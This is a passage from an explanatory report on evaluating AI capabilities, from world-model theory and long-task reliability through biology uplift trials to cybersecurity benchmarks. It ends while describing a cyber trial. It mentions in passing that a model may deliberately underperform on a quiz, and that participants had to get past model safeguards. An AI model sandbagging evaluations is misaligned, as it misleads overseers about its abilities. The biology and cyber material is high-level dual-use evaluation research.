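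The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an agent learns the probabilities of rare events. If an event has a probability of 1%, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ on goals of depth 51 could be wrong about that probability by 2.1 percentage points, more than twice its actual value. It might act as though the event never happens. This is a large gap for safety, since serious accidents are often rare.

Finally, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent able to adapt to a large set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar environment. Suppose that an engine's temperature gauge and warning light always change together. An agent can plan well without knowing which one drives the other, until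 someone disconnects one of them.

### Brooks's robots

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued for nearly the opposite view in 1991. In Richens and colleagues' summary, he held that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently by continually sensing and acting, without learning any explicit representation. *Intelligence without Representation*, a history of the argument, quotes his later remark that critics often took him to be advocating "absolutely no representation".

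Early self-driving vehicles support the view that a system can achieve goals without understanding its world. In the 1980s, the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, funded a vehicle meant to follow a paved road in daylight. The first programs tried to build a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and plan a path along it. They failed because the camera images didn't yield accurate models. Two teams then dropped the model and wrote programs that picked out the road in the image and steered to stay on it. Both vehicles drove successfully.

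The theorem doesn't contradict this, because a road-following vehicle has only one goal and can pursue it almost moment by moment. The theorem applies to agents that are competent at a wide range of long goals. It implies that their behaviour carries information about how their environment works, but not that they have an explicit map. This is a real objection to Brooks's strongest claim, that *all* intelligent behaviour could arise without learning a model, but it does little to undermine his advice on building robots.

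In a plain-language summary of the conference version, *General agents need world models*, the researchers wrote that there is "no capability without understanding". That is stronger than what they proved. The road-following vehicle had a capability but understood very little. In the full paper, the researchers are more careful. They prove that an agent's behaviour encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

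### Knowing without doing

No matching theorem shows that an agent with an accurate world model will achieve its goals. Such an agent may still fail, for instance because it plans badly, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. It may also plan well but make mistakes in carrying out the plan.

Small slips add up quickly. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the longest task that a model can complete with a success rate of $s$:

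$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps at a 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

On a knowledge test, scores of 99% and 99.9% look almost the same, and a few faulty questions could easily hide the difference. But a model that gets 99.9% of the steps in a long task right can go ten times as far as one that gets 99% right. Sinha and colleagues point out that steady exponential growth in METR's time horizons is therefore compatible with ever smaller gains in accuracy per step.

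The formula assumes that reliability stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. To see what happens in practice, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The dictionary supplied the knowledge and the sequence of words supplied the plan, so the model only had to execute the steps.

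All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet when the best of them, Qwen3-32B, answered without reasoning first, its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. If it had been 99% reliable on every turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, even though the smaller ones also knew everything the task required.

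Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. The researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Models made more errors when the record contained more. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but errors in the record still lowered their accuracy. This is probably because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, and a text full of mistakes tends to continue with more of them.

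Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than about six numbers at once with 80% accuracy. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These are 2025 models, and the exact figures matter less now than the spread. All three could do a single step, but GPT-5 could string together about 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

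Such failures offer little reassurance. A model with a scaffold could write a short program to do the sums without error. Real tasks also often let a model notice and undo a mistake, which this scoring ignores. But real tasks involve many more possible actions, and Sinha and colleagues describe progress on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

### Abilities that a model doesn't use

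A model can also fail because it doesn't apply abilities it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. The paper tests the relevant abilities separately on subtasks, then checks whether the model uses them fully in a larger task. For example, a model that reads a voltmeter correctly whenever someone asks it to, and always picks the right spare part when given the reading, may still botch a repair because it never takes a reading.

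The paper applied this approach to models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, on tasks that required gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan. Most models were not fully goal-directed, especially when gathering information. This is a problem for goal-achievement tests of dangerous capabilities because a low score may reflect a lack of effort, which a persistent user might overcome by telling the model to check again.

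A related failure is what researchers call the knowing-doing gap, where a model works out the right thing to do and then does something else. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) illustrates it with a game in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. A standard method scores each option by combining its average payoff so far with a bonus for rarely tried options, and the player takes the option with the highest score. The researchers had Google's Gemma2 27B write out this method and calculate the scores, which they checked against the correct values. They recorded whether the model chose the highest-scoring option overall, the best of those it had already tried, or something else. Because the model writes out the scores before choosing, a wrong choice after a correct calculation can't be explained by the model not knowing them.

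In longer tasks, it is harder to tell how much an agent loses by not acting on what it knows. A shop-running agent may correctly suspect that a supplier is failing and do nothing, but the suspicion might have come too late to help. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) compares the agent with a reference program that receives the same observations, updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and acts on them. This is fairer than comparing the agent with a player who knows the hidden facts, since no agent could match that player by reasoning well. An agent scores 0 if it does no better than a simple restocking rule that ignores all warning signs, and 1 if it matches the reference program. Separate measures track how long the agent takes to detect a problem and how often it acts on what it has detected.

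Another approach is to look inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines scores for behaviour with probes, which are small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity. Researchers use the probes to look for the agent's beliefs about its surroundings and its multi-step plans, then check whether its actions make sense given those beliefs. This can help them distinguish an agent that walks into a wall because it believes there is a door from one that has the layout right and walks into the wall anyway.

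### Good performance with a bad map

Some models seem to do well without understanding their world, which appears to conflict with the theorem. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied models that generate sequences in game playing, logic puzzles and navigation. In the worlds they considered, the same move from the same state always leads to the same next state, as a left turn at a given corner always leads to the same street.

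Their measures build on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which says that in such systems two sequences of moves lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. If two routes end at the same corner, a model with a coherent map should therefore accept the same onward journeys after each. If they end at different corners, at least one onward journey should be possible from only one of them. The models did well on existing tests of world models, but by these stricter measures their world models were far less coherent than they had appeared. Vafa and colleagues also found that such models can fail when a task changes slightly. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, concludes from this work that passing tests of individual steps doesn't guarantee coherence over a long sequence.

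Researchers still disagree about whether particular models have accurate world models. According to *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), some have argued that models trained on chess games have world models consistent with the real rules, while others found that a model trained on the board game Othello had only a fragmented one. The paper warns that probes can make a world model look sound when it isn't, and proposes testing models on sequences designed to cause errors.

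These findings fit the theorem surprisingly well. When every move has a certain outcome, each probability is 0 or 1, so $P(1-P)$ is zero and the theorem allows no error. An agent whose choices imply a street that doesn't exist must therefore have $\delta = 1$ on some multi-step goal, which means its success on that goal isn't guaranteed, however well it does on others. Vafa and colleagues observed similar fragility. The tests their models had passed required much less than the broad, long-range competence that the theorem assumes.

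Some of the apparent conflict also comes from different uses of the term "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term remains ambiguous, and that even a rule for choosing actions can count as containing a world model. Richens and colleagues say an agent has one if someone could recover the probabilities from its choices, while Vafa and colleagues require consistency across every route to the same place.

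### What the theory implies for testing

A single success is weak evidence of understanding, since the model may have stumbled on the answer or learned one routine. Success on many varied, multi-step tasks in the same environment is much stronger evidence, and a separate quiz about that environment would then add little. Understanding hardly matters for deciding whether a model can do one particular harmful thing, because a model can cause harm by rote. It matters more for guessing whether the model would also succeed against a different network or in a different laboratory.

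The theorem also gives some support to Ho and Berg's view that a poor knowledge score is reassuring, because it implies that ignorance rules out broad competence. If the betting procedure yields an estimate of 70% for an event whose true probability is 50%, then by the formula the agent can't achieve 90% of the best possible success rate on every goal of depth 15.

But a quiz differs from the betting procedure. A model may deliberately do badly on a quiz, or it may lack knowledge that it could look up during a real job. An attacker may also need only one narrow routine, which the theorem doesn't cover. A poor quiz score is therefore better evidence against general ability than against any specific threat.

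The most relevant tests of knowledge would have a model predict what will happen after an action, or after several in a row, since the theorem shows that this knowledge is necessary. Testing recall of facts about a domain would be less relevant. Evaluators could also change the environment slightly, for instance by closing a road, because a model with a poor map may look competent until it has to take a detour.

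Two models with the same high knowledge score may differ enormously in how long they can work without a fatal mistake. Evaluators can measure part of that difference safely with the dictionary task, which tests how long a model can follow a plan and contains nothing hazardous. Multiplying the result by a knowledge score would still give only a crude forecast. It would underestimate a model that can use tools and repair its mistakes, and overestimate one that has to make the plan itself.

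## Do good answers about biology carry over to the laboratory?

In February 2026, two research teams published uplift studies of biology novices and got very different results. Both gave some participants the leading AI models of mid-2025 and the rest only the internet. In one study, participants answered questions and wrote code at a computer, and the models helped them a great deal. In the other, participants worked with cells and DNA in a laboratory, and those with models finished the main sequence of tasks no more often than those without. Because the models came from about the same time, comparing the results gives some idea of how much good answers help a person do laboratory work.

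### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues ran the computer-based study for the data company Scale AI and for SecureBio, and reported it in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). They used eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity and two groups of novices. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between tasks with models and tasks without, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people, with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience, worked on long coding problems, usually one each, with or without models. They had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

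Participants without models could search the web with AI summaries turned off. Participants with models could consult several and compare the answers. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them. The paper's summary describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's:

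$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

At an accuracy of 5%, the odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18%, so accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half. The gap between the odds ratio and the rise in accuracy is wider at higher starting points, where the same odds ratio would take someone from 50% to 81%, which is less than double. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, and even the low end would take a novice from 5% to about 12%.

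On the strictly scored Virology Capabilities Test, novices got 5.1% with only a search engine and 27.7% with models. If every question had five statements, those scores would mean judging about 55% of statements correctly without models, barely better than a coin flip, and 77% with them. Expert virologists scored 22%, less than the novices with models. Novices with models also beat experts on two of the three other tests that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On the third, a molecular biology test, experts scored higher, with 32.5% against 25.3%.

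Models gave no measurable help on one of the eight tests, a long virology design problem. Participants averaged 0.582 out of 1 without models and 0.534 with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is because they gave everyone the published paper that the task was based on, so participants could read the information they needed instead of searching for it. The models didn't get the paper. If that explanation is right, much of the models' value on the other tests lay in finding information that novices couldn't find by themselves. But the researchers accidentally left out a required part of the participants' instructions, and some models refused to answer, so this result is weak evidence.

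Zhang and colleagues also tested the models without a human, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, and the models often did better alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2% and novices using models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so some of the gap probably came from novices overruling good answers.

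The result was reversed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that back-and-forth with a model helps on less structured problems. However, a few participants found full questions from this exam online, so leaked answers may have raised the novices' score.

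These results are good evidence that mid-2025 models could help a novice produce much better answers. The study compares people with and without AI, but its scores come mostly from a knowledge test that a person and a model take together. Only ten people answered the written questions, and some participants had experience in evaluating or prompting models. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect on physical laboratory work as an urgent open question.

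### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) addressed this question in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they came to a laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week.

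The models ran without safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, so the classifiers can't explain the result. They probably made little difference in the computer study either, where 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards.

The trial's five tasks stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive through several rounds of growth, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus of a kind widely used in gene therapy, and measure a quantity of RNA. The main outcome was completing the middle three tasks. The organisers gave a goal for each task but no procedure, so participants had to work out the method themselves and choose materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Participants had a fully equipped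 laboratory and unlimited attempts. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 participants with models completed the sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models reducing a novice's chance of finishing by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Two more successes among the participants with models would have put that group ahead.

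The models seem to have helped most with growing cells, where 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without. If models made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% standard. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a gap that does meet the standard. This second comparison is less reliable because it drops people who left partway through, which partly undoes the random assignment. But participants with models also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, and it seems more likely than not that the models helped.

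Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted one statistical model to all five tasks, allowing for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimate that AI help would multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, with an 85.5% probability that the true figure is above 1. This is only a reasonable best guess, because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the results and it generalises from just five tasks to a whole class of laboratory work.

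Participants with models also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed every step except the DNA assembly. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so an early lead in a task can show up again at every later step. A separate analysis that treats each task as a single sequence of steps puts the probability that models helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

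### What the trial could detect

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core sequence without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) had forecast lower rates of 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder than either group expected, and so few people succeeded that the trial couldn't measure a difference in success very well.

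The researchers calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. Those ratios would raise the share of people who finish from 6.6% to about 12% and 17%, respectively. If models had nearly doubled a novice's chance of finishing, the trial would probably have missed it.

The laboratory trial would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in the computer study. That study's odds ratio of 4.16 would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 23%. This is 3.4 times the rate without models, and the trial's interval for the ratio of completion rates only goes up to 2.62. The low end of the computer study's range, an odds ratio of 2.63, would have raised the completion rate to about 16%, an increase that falls within the trial's interval. So the models most likely helped less in the laboratory than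 at the computer, but the true difference could be much smaller than the two headline results suggest.

Active Site says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems about right. The trial doesn't prove that models didn't help.

One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), says that the result surprised most domain experts and superforecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. It also settled part of an older disagreement about how well novices do without any AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together once they had seen the result and each other's forecasts. Forecasters also said that if models multiplied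 success by five in a future trial, they would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to be twice as high. They evidently don't expect risk to rise in proportion to success in a laboratory, presumably because an outbreak depends on many other things.

### Why a good answer may not reach the bench

Part of the explanation is probably who writes the question. Experts write the questions in a biology benchmark, using the right technical terms and including the facts that matter. In the laboratory, novices have to notice what has gone wrong, decide which details to report and write the question themselves. For example, someone who tells a model that a generator runs for a few minutes, stalls and restarts after a rest will probably get useful advice, while someone who types "generator broken" will get a list of things to check. Novices are also worse at recognising a wrong answer, as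 Hong and colleagues point out, and at knowing what to ask next.

Participants in the trial sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a dish of cells might have been the quickest way to find out what was wrong with it. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. That could mean the models were of little use, or that they helped but struggling participants used them more, which hid the benefit.

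Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think the models were less helpful, while participants without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

If participants struggled mainly because they used the models badly, the trial underestimates what a more practised user could achieve. The organiser writing for METR considers this possibility important for safety, because real users have months to learn and other people can build tools that make a model easier to use. But the trial was easier than real misuse in other ways, which would lead it to overestimate what users could achieve. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one continuous project, and some tasks were simpler than their real counterparts. Nobody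 knows which effect is larger.

The main outcome also required success at three tasks, so doing better at one could easily leave the overall result unchanged. A novice who grew healthy cells with a model's help still had to assemble the DNA, and many participants with models failed at that.

### Wrong advice on a desk problem

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the research institute RAND reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out why the models had helped so little. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrates on the DNA assembly task. Before starting any lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable method for joining them. Anyone who can read and compare the sequences can make these choices at a desk.

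According to the original results, nearly everyone in the group with models made the choice correctly. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 56 had requested the right pieces, yet only 12 went on to produce the required DNA. That looked like strong evidence that novices know what to do and can't do it. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the notebooks to see what each person actually used in their last attempt:

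| Outcome of the DNA assembly task | Participants with models |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used a workable combination and failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, only 29 ended up with a combination that could have worked. The other 31 would have failed on that attempt even with perfect technique. In the transcripts, the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues had also noted that the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials.

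A large part of the failure was therefore one of knowledge, because these 31 people had the wrong plan before they began the lab work. This differs from the usual reading of the trial, which is that the models knew the biology but the novices couldn't turn that knowledge into results. Evaluators would have had warning of the failure from a knowledge test that posed this exact problem in the words novices used. Hong and colleagues had chosen the models partly for their scores on benchmarks that include DNA assembly problems, so the fault lies at least partly in the questions on those benchmarks. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models were much less reliable when the prompt was poor, which a benchmark of well-written questions would not reveal.

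Of the 29 people with a workable combination, 12 succeeded. That is 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count of 56 implies. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper limit on the success rate for the hands-on work. The 29 were probably not typical, since people careful enough to choose correctly, or to catch a model's mistake, may also be more careful at the bench. If all 60 had used a workable combination, between 12 and about 25 would probably have succeeded. The lower figure assumes that everyone who chose wrongly would have failed anyway, and the higher one assumes that they would have done as well as the 29.

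So correct advice on this one decision might have doubled the number of successes, but only on the generous assumption. Even with a workable plan, 17 of 29 people failed. Some of them may have received bad advice at a later stage, but clumsy or inexperienced technique very likely played a part.

These counts also cover only the group with models, so they show where people failed but not whether the same people would have chosen better with a search engine. Hong and colleagues found that participants with models placed their first request for materials sooner and asked for the correct materials about as often as the others. The recount makes the second finding less informative, because a request could count as correct even if the person then used the wrong pieces.

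Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes. The newer models recommend the right pieces and the right method, and they handle poor prompts better. The second improvement may matter more for novices, who will keep writing poor prompts. Turner (2026), in *November 2026 links*, quotes the reanalysis's conclusion that the models in the trial did not provide the help that a current text-based source could have. The trial's result therefore probably understates what a novice could do with a 2026 model, at least on this task. We can't tell by how much from the transcripts alone, because the novices were responding to the older models' advice.

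### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Much of the argument about these results concerns tacit knowledge, the skills and judgement that people have but find hard to write down or teach. Zhang and colleagues describe it, along with specialised expertise, as historically one of the most important barriers to biological weapons. If it still is, models that score well on written tests may add little danger, because they can't put the missing skills and judgement into words.

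In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on the idea of a tacit knowledge barrier. They and their co-authors at SecureBio draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. Part of their complaint is that the term covers very different things. Some tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't. Some is muscle memory, which comes only with practice, and some exists only across a team whose members each know part of the job. A model can plausibly supply the unwritten judgement, but muscle memory can't come from text, which can only tell people what to practise.

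Jia and colleagues then estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, that carrying out a whole procedure in the right order or recognising a common fault takes weeks to months, and that diagnosing a failure no document describes takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier for novices, but they think the simplest routes to harm don't require it. They also note that many people have already learned the basics, including 7,500 students a year in one international biology competition and the holders of some 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects that US institutions awarded in 2022.

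Those numbers don't show that someone can learn the same skills alone. Students have working equipment, and teachers and classmates who notice when they do something wrong. A person with harmful intentions would want to avoid most of those people. Active Site's trial is more relevant because its participants had no instructor. Its results give some support to both sides.

More than half of the participants who had only the internet grew the cells successfully, which supports Jia and colleagues. The organisers had expected this task to be hard because people traditionally learn sterile technique and the visual assessment of cells from a mentor. If an untrained person can learn a supposedly tacit skill from videos in eight weeks, it was never much of a barrier. The reanalysis also supports their case, since it reclassifies 31 of the failures in DNA assembly as errors in planning rather than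 in manual technique.

However, more than nine in ten participants failed to complete the core sequence, whether or not they had models. They had about 150 hours, unlimited attempts, a fully stocked laboratory and no need for secrecy, whereas real attempts would face all the problems that the trial removed. Wrong advice about DNA explains some of the failures, but not those of the 17 people who had a workable plan. The preference for YouTube also suggests that novices needed to see the work done, and Hong and colleagues think that some skills may be easier to convey by demonstration than by text.

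Defenders of the barrier also argue that a person may learn each basic skill within weeks and still fail at a long project. All the skills must work on the same occasion, and an early mistake may not show until much later. Jia and colleagues answer that competence does not require perfection and that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. Each point is probably true of some procedures. The trial required complete success at set standards, so a person who needed only a rough result might have done better than its completion rates suggest.

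Turner (2026), in *October 2026 links*, quotes a passage in which Jia and colleagues object to treating inexperience as a categorical barrier to developing a biological weapon. They do not think that anyone who learns basic laboratory skills is immediately well equipped to develop one. This limited argument is convincing. The trial showed that inexperience makes failure likely, but a small minority of novices completed the sequence without AI, and even a small minority matters in a safety argument about rare catastrophes.

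Jia and colleagues say that history supports the further suggestion that a lack of laboratory skills does not hold novices back. This is harder to accept, because presumably few people have seriously tried, and the reasons for their failures are hard to separate. Zhang and colleagues also overreach when they infer from their computer study that models may be lowering the barrier of tacit technical knowledge, since their participants did no laboratory work. At most, the study shows that models can supply the sort of practical judgement that an expert can write down.

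The dispute affects what evaluators should test next. If most of the barrier is knowledge, each new model may remove some of it, and written tests that resemble real novices' questions would show this. If most of it is manual skill, better answers will make little difference to novices, and the danger lies with people who already have the skill or can hire it. According to the reanalysis, as Turner quotes it, the field should then pay more attention to insiders and to AI agents that misuse contract laboratories or "cloud labs", which carry out experiments that customers order remotely.

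### Laboratories without novices

A model that can order experiments from a machine doesn't need a person with the manual skill to do them. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments and coordinate the instruments that carry them out. In demonstrations, the agents improved a process for making DNA. They also stored a digital message in DNA and recovered it.

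Such a system moves the practical skill from the person making the request to the people who built the laboratory. Humans configured AutoDNA, prepared and replenished its supplies, fixed some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not cells or animals. As Turner notes, the work does not show that novices could use such a laboratory to do anything dangerous. But results from novices at a bench won't show how much a model can achieve through automated equipment, so evaluators would need to test the agent and the equipment together.

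An agent in charge of a laboratory also has to decide what to do after an experiment gives a confusing result. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested this with 20 decisions from real research records. (This test, from Gamow Labs, is different from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench.) Each agent received the records that existed when the original scientists chose their next experiment, but not the scientists' interpretation or decision. It then had to commit to a next step, and graders checked the answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had done.

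The two best agents, running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, and the weakest of the five met 18%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When the researchers added a one-sentence hint, the answers showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge but hadn't applied it. An expert working with an agent could supply that hint, but a novice probably couldn't. Participants in Active Site's trial faced the same difficulty when they had to write their own questions.

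These scores shouldn't reassure anyone very much. Each agent had one attempt per task, the researchers had reworked any task that was too easy for a model, and the laboratory's decision may not have been the only sensible one. Choosing the next experiment in drug discovery is also harder than following a known procedure, which might be all that much misuse requires. But the test does show that as late as September 2026, leading models could explain laboratory results well and still be poor at deciding what to do about them. Developers have started to measure related skills themselves. For example, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in November 2026 that require agents to interpret raw experimental data.

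None of this replaces another trial with people in a laboratory, and nobody appears to have published one of comparable size using 2026 models. People and time are bigger obstacles than money. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. According to METR's post, it cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. The trial's organiser would like such trials about every six months, with several models in each, so that researchers can check whether the quicker written tests still predict anything about performance in the laboratory.

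## Does security knowledge carry over to successful attacks?

Biology novices had to turn a model's advice into physical work, but in computer security a model can run the commands itself. Researchers can therefore ask a model about attacks, have the same model attempt one, and compare the results.

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, October 2025) reports that models scored about 70% on questions about security, 20% to 40% in contests where two AI teams attacked each other's systems while defending their own, and 22% on exercises that involved breaking into robots. The paper concludes that a model's knowledge of security does not imply an ability to attack or defend.

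### Comparing a quiz with a contest

Those percentages measure different things. The 70% is the share of multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly. If each question has four options, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 70% on average. Guessing adds little to scores on the live exercises, because a guess rarely succeeds in breaking into a computer.

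The win rates of 20% to 40% are the share of machines on which a model beat a particular opponent. In one 20-minute match across ten machines, OpenAI's GPT-5 won on four, lost on two and tied on four against alias1, a model from the researchers' own company. Two flawless models would tie on every machine, so each would have a win rate of 0%. The match records are better evidence of weakness than the win rates, because they show that the teams rarely broke in.

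The 22% comes from alias1 alone, which completed 6 of the 27 robot exercises. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues think models do badly on these exercises because their training data contains little about the software robots use. That would be a lack of knowledge, and the question sets mostly covered ordinary software, networks and cryptography. The robot result therefore doesn't show that a model knew what to do and failed to do it.

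Even if knowledge carried over perfectly, an easy quiz and a hard exercise would give different percentages. It is more informative to ask whether the models that know more also achieve more. Four of the models took all the question sets and at least some of the exercises:

| Model | Average on four question sets | Basic exercises | Harder exercises (Cybench) | Small simulated networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
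| alias0 | 79% | 67% | 14% | 30% |
| alias1 | 77% | 67% | 31% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 58% | 28% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72% | 45% | 10% | not tested |

GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B had almost the same knowledge score, but GPT-5 solved nearly three times as many of the harder exercises. The model with the best knowledge score, alias0, did half as well as GPT-5 on those exercises and on the simulated networks. Four models are too few to establish much, and their knowledge scores are all within seven points. Still, this comparison supports the paper's conclusion better than its headline percentages do, because each column uses the same test for all four models.

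The scaffold made a difference too, though probably a smaller one than the paper's headline figure suggests. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues report that alias1, running in their own scaffold, CAI, scored more than 2.6 times as many points as the next-best agent. That comparison covers only two of the easiest machines, and it uses alias1's best scores from four matches but each rival's scores from a single match. In its matches against Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, alias1 took about 57% of the points, roughly a third more than its opponent. Every scaffold ran a different model, so even this gap combines the effects of scaffold and model. GPT-4 Turbo's jump on a security test after a change of scaffold is stronger evidence that scaffolds matter.

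The researchers work for Alias Robotics, which sells security software and makes both CAI and the alias models. They had a commercial reason to find that general-purpose models need help from specialised tools, and they recommend CAI by name. But they published results in which rivals beat alias1, so there is no obvious reason to distrust the scores themselves.

Their scores have held up better than their interpretation. They said the contests exposed a limit that "current architectures cannot surpass". The best model in their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 46% of the Cybench exercises. By June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench. Models' security knowledge did exceed their success at attacks in 2025, but on this test the gap closed within months.

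### People with chatbots, then agents alone

RAND ran a randomised trial, commissioned by UK AISI, to test whether advice from AI models helps people carry out cyberattacks. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, recruited 157 people, from novices to people with technical backgrounds. Half could consult AI models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted three attack chains from beginning to end on systems prepared for the trial.

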